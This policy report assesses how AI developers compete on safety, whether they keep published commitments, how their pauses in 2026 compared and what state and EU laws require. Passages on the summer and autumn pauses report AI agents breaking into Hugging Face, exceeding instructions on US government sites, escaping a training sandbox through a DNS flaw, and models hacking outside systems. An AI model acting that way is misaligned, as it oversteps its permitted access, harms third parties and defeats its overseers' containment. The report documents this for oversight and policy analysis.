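Anthropic's answer to these problems is that a careful company can make its rivals more careful by competing well. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes a "race to the top" in which developers must compete to build the safest and most secure systems. If a leading company shows that a safeguard works without ruining the product, customers will ask other companies for it, employees will want to work where it exists, and lawmakers can require it without being told it is impossible.

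There is some evidence that safeguards spread from one developer to others. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies added filters like its own to guard against biological weapons. GovAI welcomes a promise in Anthropic's current framework to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. If every developer made that promise, one company's improvement would spread to all of them, as long as it added little cost.

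AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment*, an optimistic account from an American think tank, reports that misbehaviour in automated tests also fell during 2025 at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but not at xAI. Competition should reward this improvement because customers want a model that does what they ask. It rewards protecting the model's weights from theft less, because customers see little difference until a theft happens.

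Critics object that the argument depends on everyone joining in. *Don't rely on a race to the top* notes that Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic, and argues that competitive pressure can improve safety but does not ensure that every developer is safe enough. It also calls for regulation to "lift up the floor." A rival can also profit from a leader's restraint. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal for classified military networks hours after the Defense Department cut its use of Claude over Anthropic's limits on weapons and surveillance.

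Suppose one firm in the two-firm game commits to being careful before its rival chooses. At *L* = 200 the rival does best by being careful too, and both get 37.5. At *L* = 50 the rival does best by being fast, and the careful firm gets only 8.5. Leading by example therefore works if the rival already fears a disaster enough but doesn't trust others to hold back, and fails if the rival would take advantage of the leader's care.

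The larger models give mixed support for restraint by a single developer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that one firm's credible commitment to caution can slow the others and leave all of them better off. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partially, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than the same rule applied to all.

A commitment also has to be believable. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can sustain restraint when rivals can see them and detect a breach. GovAI reports that some people lost trust in Anthropic's promises after it dropped its commitment to pause, and worries that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

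## Whether developers keep their published commitments

The best reason to believe a developer's promise to be careful is a record of kept promises. Judging that record means asking whether the company published a policy, whether the policy is strong, and whether the company followed it. Anyone can check a company's website for a published policy. Judging the policy's strength requires a standard to compare it with. Finding out whether staff followed it usually requires access to the company, and researchers have learned least about this last question.

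### The promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the US government about testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the promises, such as whether the company has a programme to detect dishonest insiders. Two researchers separately marked every company on every indicator, and the whole team then settled the disagreements.

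The study counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. A company got a point if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and nothing otherwise. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
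|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated images and sound | 92% | Companies without such models got full marks |
| Report on models publicly | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Study risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified for sharing with the government |
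| Test models by red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The last row has two averages because the paper's text gives Palantir zero for protecting weights, while its tables give the company full marks. Both averages are low, but they may exaggerate the problem. Only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of security could help a thief. Some signatories also build few models of their own. Still, Anthropic disclosed a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments, so other companies could probably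 have disclosed something too.

Some of the high scores are also misleading. Every company described its models' capabilities, but each had reason to, because it is good advertising. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation.

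The two markers agreed on 363 of the 480 marks, or 76%. Two people who each said yes at random about half the time would agree on 50%, so 76% is roughly midway between chance and perfect agreement. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises. With this much disagreement, OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic means very little.

### Publishing a framework after Seoul

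At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, they agreed to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They were to publish the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

By December 2025, twelve of the 20 had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR did not count either among the twelve.

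A table in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies, is the closest thing to a 2026 audit of the Seoul promises. Mistral and Z.ai had published no framework more than a year after the deadline. The table lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented", and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. But the institute took at least some of this information from the companies' own survey answers, so a company that admits its work is unfinished can look worse than one that judges its progress generously.

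### How strong the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assesses the twelve published policies against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It was written for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. The assessment gives equal weight to how companies identify risks, analyse them, reduce them and govern the process. On each criterion, a policy scores from 0%, for not mentioning the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may consider" acting.

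Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, an Emirati company, was third with 24%, although SaferAI helped write its framework. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding. Aviation has had decades to develop its safety practices, while the first AI safety framework appeared in 2023.

Companies could score much higher by copying one another. A framework that combined their best provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The difference is largest in governance, where it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies already know how to set up a board committee or an audit team, so low governance scores are harder to excuse than a lack of methods for measuring the risks of a new technology.

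The detailed findings on governance show what many companies had left out:

- On oversight by a board risk committee, only OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, scored above 25%. Both got 90%.
- On internal audit, seven of the twelve scored zero, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Microsoft had the highest score, 50%.
- On having an executive in charge of risk, eight scored zero. Anthropic got 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer.
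- On promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, all twelve scored zero.

Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model, but companies did much worse at saying who would check that process.

A good score shows only that a policy contains the right promises. Naver got 90% on board oversight but 10% overall. A company could earn full marks for setting capability thresholds even if they are too high to catch anything dangerous. The method also misses good practices that a company has not put in its framework. Stelling and colleagues accept these limits, but argue that companies should make such commitments publicly so that others can hold them to account.

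### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers more than written policies. A panel of seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, including test results, lawsuits, military work and safety research. They graded companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Reviewers could decide how much each indicator mattered, which let them use their expertise but makes the grades harder to reproduce.

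No company got more than a C+ overall. The table compares these grades with the results of the other studies.

| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Published safety framework | Strength of framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | 33% | C |
| Google | 77% | Yes | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | Yes | 18% | Not included |
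| Amazon | 67% | Yes | 18% | Not included |
| xAI | Did not sign | Yes | 16% | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | No | – | D− |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | No | – | D− |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | – | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No | – | F |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard, while Stelling and colleagues compared frameworks with an ideal. The companies' ranking is more informative than their percentages, but it also depends on what researchers count. Meta's framework scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind's because its commitments are more explicit, but Google DeepMind gets the better grade from the institute, whose reviewers also considered its research and testing.

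The studies agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead, but this agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. The institute used SaferAI's criteria and evidence for its section on frameworks, although its own panel chose the grades. The institute also campaigns for limits on AI, and companies get credit on two of its ten information-sharing indicators for answering its survey and for supporting a call it organised to prohibit superintelligence. Five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began, and its overall grade fell from D to F, though it also had other problems, including reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors.

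The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause. Such changes also limit what compliance scores can show, because a company can improve its record by replacing a demanding promise with an easy one, without becoming more careful.

### Early and late adopters, American and Chinese developers

Companies that committed early tend to score better. The seven that signed the White House commitments in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so the extra two months probably explain little of the gap. The three safety frameworks published before the Seoul summit, by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, average 29%, and the other nine average 16%.

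But signing early may not have made companies more careful. The White House approached the leading developers first, and they had more staff to do the work and faced more public attention. Inflection signed in July 2023 and still scored only 37%, below the average of the later group. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024. The other six early signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and all scored at least 67%. Being a large frontier developer may therefore matter more than signing early.

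Nine of the eleven American companies that signed at Seoul had published a framework by December 2025, but none of the three Chinese signatories had. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed. In the 2026 index, the five American companies average 1.8 on a scale where a C is worth 2, and the three Chinese companies average 0.7. But Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than xAI, and the French company Mistral scored lowest.

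These figures are weak evidence of whether Chinese companies keep their commitments, because a company that hasn't published a framework has none to break, and Chinese developers have made promises elsewhere. METR points to an article on how China's own AI Safety Commitments mirror those from Seoul. Chinese developers also work under binding national rules that affect what they disclose, so the Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules. The reviewers still wanted Chinese companies to publish full frameworks.

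### Late system cards and shorter tests

System cards offer one of the few ways for outsiders to check what a company did, because anyone can compare a model's release date with the date of its card. In 2025 three large developers released models without a card:

| Model | Released | System card | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Mid-April | Google considered the first release experimental |
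| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | August | An adviser said xAI had tested it for dangerous capabilities |

Google's explanation is weak, because calling a release experimental does not make the model any safer for its users. OpenAI has a better case, because the July 2023 White House promises covered only models more powerful than the best then available, and companies have good reason not to write a long report on every small update. But OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 fell outside its duty to report.

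xAI's release of Grok 4 is the clearest breach. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released it without a model card, even though it had promised in its framework to share test results. They also found that the model exceeded cybersecurity thresholds in xAI's February draft, and that xAI left those thresholds out of the final framework it published in August. Yet xAI got 75% for its written commitment to tell the public about risks, one of the highest scores on that criterion.

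These cases fit a wider trend. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* reports that developers became less transparent about their models in 2025, after improving the year before.

The time a company spends on testing is harder to check. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI staff had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but said it had not cut corners. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers now had only days, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

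METR's difficulties with o3 that same month suggest that the shorter schedule weakened testing, although automation can save time without making tests worse. OpenAI had not promised a minimum number of days. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming at the end of 2024, but their method could establish that OpenAI had tested the listed risks, not whether the testers had enough time.

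Other promises are difficult to check even when they have a date. The Frontier Model Forum announced in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats and dangerous capabilities, but did not say which companies had shared what. Meta told the Future of Life Institute about a whistleblowing policy that the institute's reviewers thought reasonable, but they marked the company down because it had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it. The reviewers could compare the policy with Meta's conduct only because the dispute had become public.

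Outside auditors could check conduct that never becomes public. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, G42 promised an annual external audit, and Anthropic promised a roughly annual review of its compliance. Anthropic's reviewers would check whether staff had followed the required procedures, not whether the resulting decisions were sound. That is still valuable because an auditor can establish whether a test was skipped or an approval is missing.

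An auditor also needs a commitment specific enough that a company could break it. xAI's framework said that if a model posed "material and unjustifiable" risks, the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", so xAI could leave the system running and still comply.

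## What developers did when rivals did not slow down

Even a precise commitment protects nobody if the company rewrites it when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their published commitments to account for less careful rivals. But in the second half of 2026, each held back some of its most advanced work while competitors carried on.

### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

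OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the company release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, whatever its rivals did. The April 2025 version added an exception. OpenAI wrote when it announced the change that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements."

Before using the exception, OpenAI must confirm that the rival's system has changed the risks and judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall danger. It must also publicly admit that it is weakening them, and keep them more protective than the rival's.

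OpenAI reasoned that when a rival's model lacks safeguards, the world becomes more dangerous and OpenAI's own safeguards achieve less. If a criminal can get the same help elsewhere, ChatGPT's refusal mostly inconveniences honest users.

The weakness is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met these conditions and compares itself with the least careful company. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a reckless rival at 40. If OpenAI judged the added risk to be small, it could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. Every other developer with a similar exception could do the same, so one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

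OpenAI tightened its safeguards for Astra, its most demanding case so far, rather than loosening them. Axios reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, so the exception may be changed or removed.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models advanced faster than its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The original policy made an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. In October 2024, six months before OpenAI made an exception for careless rivals, Anthropic added one in a footnote. The company said that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised in that case to press the US government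 for regulation.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise. Its new policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. *Time* magazine reported that the company now promises to "delay" development only if it considers itself the leader of the race and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

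Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company's other reasons were that its tests had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political mood in Washington had turned against regulation, and that no single company could reach the highest levels of security without outside help. These are real difficulties, but ambiguous test results are also a reason for more caution, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has not shown that it is safe.

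The new terms, which dropped Anthropic's fixed stopping rule, took effect on the day the company opened Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, to wide internal use. The model probably did not prompt the change, because a policy revision takes months to prepare.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, warned in the same *Time* article of a "frog-boiling" effect. If no threshold is set in advance, the danger can grow a little with each model without any single model causing alarm.

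### The value of a promise that rivals don't share

Critics can fairly say that a promise to pause is needed only when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and that the disadvantage is greatest when rivals are close. A company that drops the promise because rivals are close had therefore promised very little. Anthropic can reply that its promise protects no one if no other developer keeps a similar one. Which side is right depends partly on the risk.

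The argument that one developer's restraint achieves little if rivals continue is strongest for misuse by outsiders. If three companies sell equally capable models and one withdraws, an attacker can use the other two. The argument is weaker for theft and for harmful actions by the models themselves, because each company's models add a separate risk. Suppose that each of three developers has an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a model and causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then about 5.9% a year. If one developer keeps its promise to stop and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 4.0%, so its restraint makes people safer even though the others did not stop.

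The pause could still backfire by making the other two developers more dangerous. In this example, the risk from each of them would have to rise from 2% to about 3% to cancel the benefit. That might happen if the company that stopped had been doing much of the safety research, or if its customers switched to its rivals and their money paid for faster work there.

RogerDearnaley, a commenter on a forum post discussed below, gives a numerical argument for staying in the race. A company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it builds the technology, and a 60% chance if anyone else does, would expect to lower the odds of a good outcome by stopping alone. The logic is sound, but two rival companies can't both be right if each believes this about itself. If the true figure is 60% for both, they have raced because of an advantage that neither has.

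A unilateral promise can also influence rivals. In the two-firm game described earlier, with a loss of 200, a firm does best to be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 35% likely to be careful too. When Anthropic dropped its promise, it gave other developers a reason to lower their estimate of how likely it was to be careful.

### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI had two reasons to slow down in the summer of 2026. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August it decided it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date, until smaller runs and tests produced more evidence that the resulting model would behave well. Fortune's *OpenAI says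 it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of its development over safety.

During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and let some Astra jobs resume once they met the new security rules, giving priority to safety research. It released Astra on 3 September, just over two weeks after announcing the pause.

It is hard to tell which of the two reasons mattered more. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its announcement lists the break-in first. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), an Associated Press report, dates OpenAI's first halt to July, before the finding about Astra. Condon may have meant the immediate stop on running code in the company's research clusters.

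OpenAI was also following a rule it had written in advance. Axios reported on 7 August that the company's Preparedness Framework required the slowdown on Astra. This is one of the few public cases of a developer following its safety framework when doing so was expensive.

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued in a 186-page risk report that it would not need to pause its most capable models if staff followed the safeguards it described. Axios called this a reversal of roles, because Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. Anthropic said its commitment to safety had not changed, and that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's.

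The two companies could both have been right, since they had different models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", and Anthropic may have had less of a problem. But neither Anthropic nor Meta could reasonably treat the danger as OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. Meta had a similar case that month. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, relays Meta's disclosure that a model in development had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company made a configuration error.

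OpenAI seems to have expected others to continue. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to "prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, welcomed the pause. She argued that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay. By that measure, OpenAI's two weeks were too short, because its improved barriers failed a month later.

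### The September escape

Over the weekend of 19 and 20 September, an OpenAI agent escaped from a training sandbox. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face break-in had not been enough. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that experimental models had reached outside services by exploiting a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses.

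OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped using them internally. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed. People outside the company could still use the models it had already released, including Astra.

Radar Digital reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which puts the start of the pause at about 20 September. Condon dates OpenAI's decision to halt to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, and posted it elsewhere online. If Radar Digital's dates are right, these disclosures cannot have caused the pause,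 although they may have affected when the public heard about it.

OpenAI began banning internet access during frontier training with this restart, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In August it had cut off access only for its riskier jobs. The second pause therefore led to a simpler and probably stronger safeguard, though OpenAI could have adopted it after the first.

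Anthropic's response was mixed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published his first essay in favour of pacing about a week before the escape, and Altman had quickly supported the idea. Altman said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) that giving more attention to safety would have drawbacks, but was worth it to keep people confident in American AI companies. Yet Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, while OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

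### Anthropic's November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Amodei said no security incident, or suspicion of one, prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) also reports, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

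The delay did not affect customers, who could still use all of Anthropic's current models. Research also continued. However, Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work from the pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams, which do most to make models more capable. Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using new models to build stronger ones.

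The announcement is in some tension with the company's position in August. Amodei wrote that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". This does not contradict the August report, which concerned earlier models, but it shows that safeguards Anthropic had recently called adequate would not be adequate for long.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, the delay would erase nearly half that lead. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, which favours a pause in AI research. The group's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though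 Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

Amodei was counting the time until one training run starts, while Lifland was estimating when AI will reach a dangerous level. Research continues during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use what the company learned in November and December. It should produce a better model than the November run would have, which makes up for much of the delay. Lifland expects the 14-day wait to slow progress more if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the takeoff, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

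Some outsiders doubted that the delay was real. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be such an outrageous deception that an employee would probably expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection against an outright lie, but less against a half-truth. If Anthropic had planned to start in late November and expected the date to slip by three weeks, staff might honestly disagree about how much of the delay was for safety.

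OpenAI responded the same day but did not announce a delay of its own. Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman called for limits on superintelligence hours after Amodei's essay appeared. OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, asks all leading developers to accept shared limits. OpenAI argued that cautious companies would otherwise fall behind, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. It cited its September pause as proof that it had already accepted "a real competitive cost".

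### Delays at Google, Meta and xAI

A developer may delay a model because of poor performance rather than caution. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. In March 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta had delayed another model, code-named Avocado, because it had not matched its rivals' performance.

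Google postponed the launch of its first Gemini models in late 2023, reportedly because they handled some non-English questions badly. At xAI, Elon Musk promised Grok 5 by the end of 2025, then moved it to 2026. Musk's launch dates often slip, and he did not present this change as a safety measure.

These delays were about quality or scheduling, so they are weak evidence of whether the three companies would hold back a model that worked well. They do suggest looking carefully at OpenAI and Anthropic, because large training projects often run late and a company has an incentive to describe an ordinary delay as a responsible one.

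### Restraint, reaction or a cheap delay

| | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and possible Critical capabilities in Astra | An agent's escape from a training sandbox | No incident, but a higher standard for the next model |
| What stopped | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned run for longer | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models, for 11 days | The start of pre-training for the next model, for at least six weeks |
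| What continued | Smaller runs, approved research and the preparation of Astra for release | Public use of released models | Research, and public use of released models |
| What the main rival did | Anthropic said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary | Anthropic called for pacing but released new models that month | OpenAI proposed shared limits and announced no delay |
| How the company described the cost | "Great cost and delays to frontier research" | "A real competitive cost" | "Very substantial" |

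OpenAI's two pauses were at least partly reactions to incidents. Both followed a security failure, the second about a month after the company announced its improvements. A company that stops after an accident is still safer than one that carries on, and OpenAI used the time to change its systems. But a company that slows down only after something goes wrong is relying on the first failure being small. Anthropic's delay was not a reaction to an incident unless the company has concealed one, and Amodei explicitly denied that there was one.

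The companies gave up little in all three cases, which partly explains their decisions. Neither took a product off the market, and OpenAI released Astra less than a month after first suspecting that it was Critical. OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that demand for Astra had forced the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan by 11 September. If OpenAI could use chips from postponed training runs to serve customers, postponing the runs would have brought in some revenue.

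Anthropic could do the same. Its contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, come to about $8 billion for six weeks. Pre-training would have used only part of that computing, and the company can meanwhile use the chips for other research or for customers. It also announced the delay 11 days after its stock market debut, so the announcement could not reduce the amount it raised, although it could still have hurt the share price. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes the debut as the largest on record. Moving more than 100 skilled employees may set the company back more than delaying the training, because their old projects will go more slowly while they are away.

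Anthropic also waited until OpenAI, its closest competitor, had lost time. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, so a six-week delay might set Anthropic back only about two and a half weeks relative to OpenAI. The comparison is rough because the companies stopped different kinds of work. OpenAI had also held its largest run for longer than two weeks. By mid-November, METR was due to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, possibly the same run.

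Having little to lose doesn't fully explain why the companies held back. OpenAI had already slowed down in August when Anthropic said publicly that it saw no need to pause. OpenAI could have used that as an excuse to restart its largest run, but kept it on hold. Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its run, although its published policy probably left it free to start on time. Both companies therefore accepted some disadvantage without a guarantee that the other would follow. Their restraint lasted for weeks, however, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

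Anthropic's delay also shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise. But outsiders could not have predicted the delay from its policy, and they can't tell what would make the company do it again. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, but he gave no test for deciding when that point had come. In August, by contrast, outsiders could compare OpenAI's conduct with a rule published more than a year earlier.

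The companies are the only source for what they lost by slowing down. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026) is less flattering in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its short-term disadvantage, sometimes does not, and sometimes is forced to act. Investors add to the pressure. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) relays a report that some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to talk less about AI's dangers, although another investor found the warnings credible.

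OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the figures that would settle the matter, such as each run's original start date, the number of chips left idle and the sales lost. Their outside evaluators may be able to see some of these figures. The METR staff inside Anthropic, for example, could probably find out whether the next model was really due to start training in November.

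## Laws, government review and public pressure

OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 under a rule it had written itself and could have changed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have turned some of the rules that companies set for themselves into legal duties. In June 2026, the US government also restricted who could use two companies' newest models, though it had much less law to rely on.

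### California, New York and the European Union

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the first law on frontier AI safety in the United States. The think tank Brookings describes the law's approach as starting with transparency and gathering evidence for later rules.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states now require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

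The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. A developer can show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act by signing and following the code. Most large American developers signed, though xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
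|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Framework | The developer must publish it and follow it | The same | The developer sends it to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
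| Internal use | The framework must cover it, and the state receives summaries of risk assessments | Risk plans and reports | Risk plans and reports |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who handle serious risks, and an anonymous internal channel | General state labour law | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
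| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | European Commission |

The New York deadlines come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The fines come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which predates the amendments. The entries on internal use in New York and the EU come from Maheshwari and colleagues.

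The fines differ enormously. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so about eight minutes of revenue would cover California's maximum fine for one violation. At the same rate, a fine of 3% of annual turnover would be about $2 billion. California's fine is so small that it does little by itself to change the incentives of a race, although a public finding that a company broke the law could harm the company much more.

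### What the law leaves to the company

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to follow practices that were once voluntary. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and release a report with each new frontier model. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. In 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a report. A large developer that did the same with a new frontier model today would be breaking the law.

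The company still writes most of the framework's content. It must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights. But it doesn't have to set a threshold at any particular level, hire an assessor or stop work when a model becomes dangerous.

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework without anyone's permission, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which the law allowed as long as the company explained the change.

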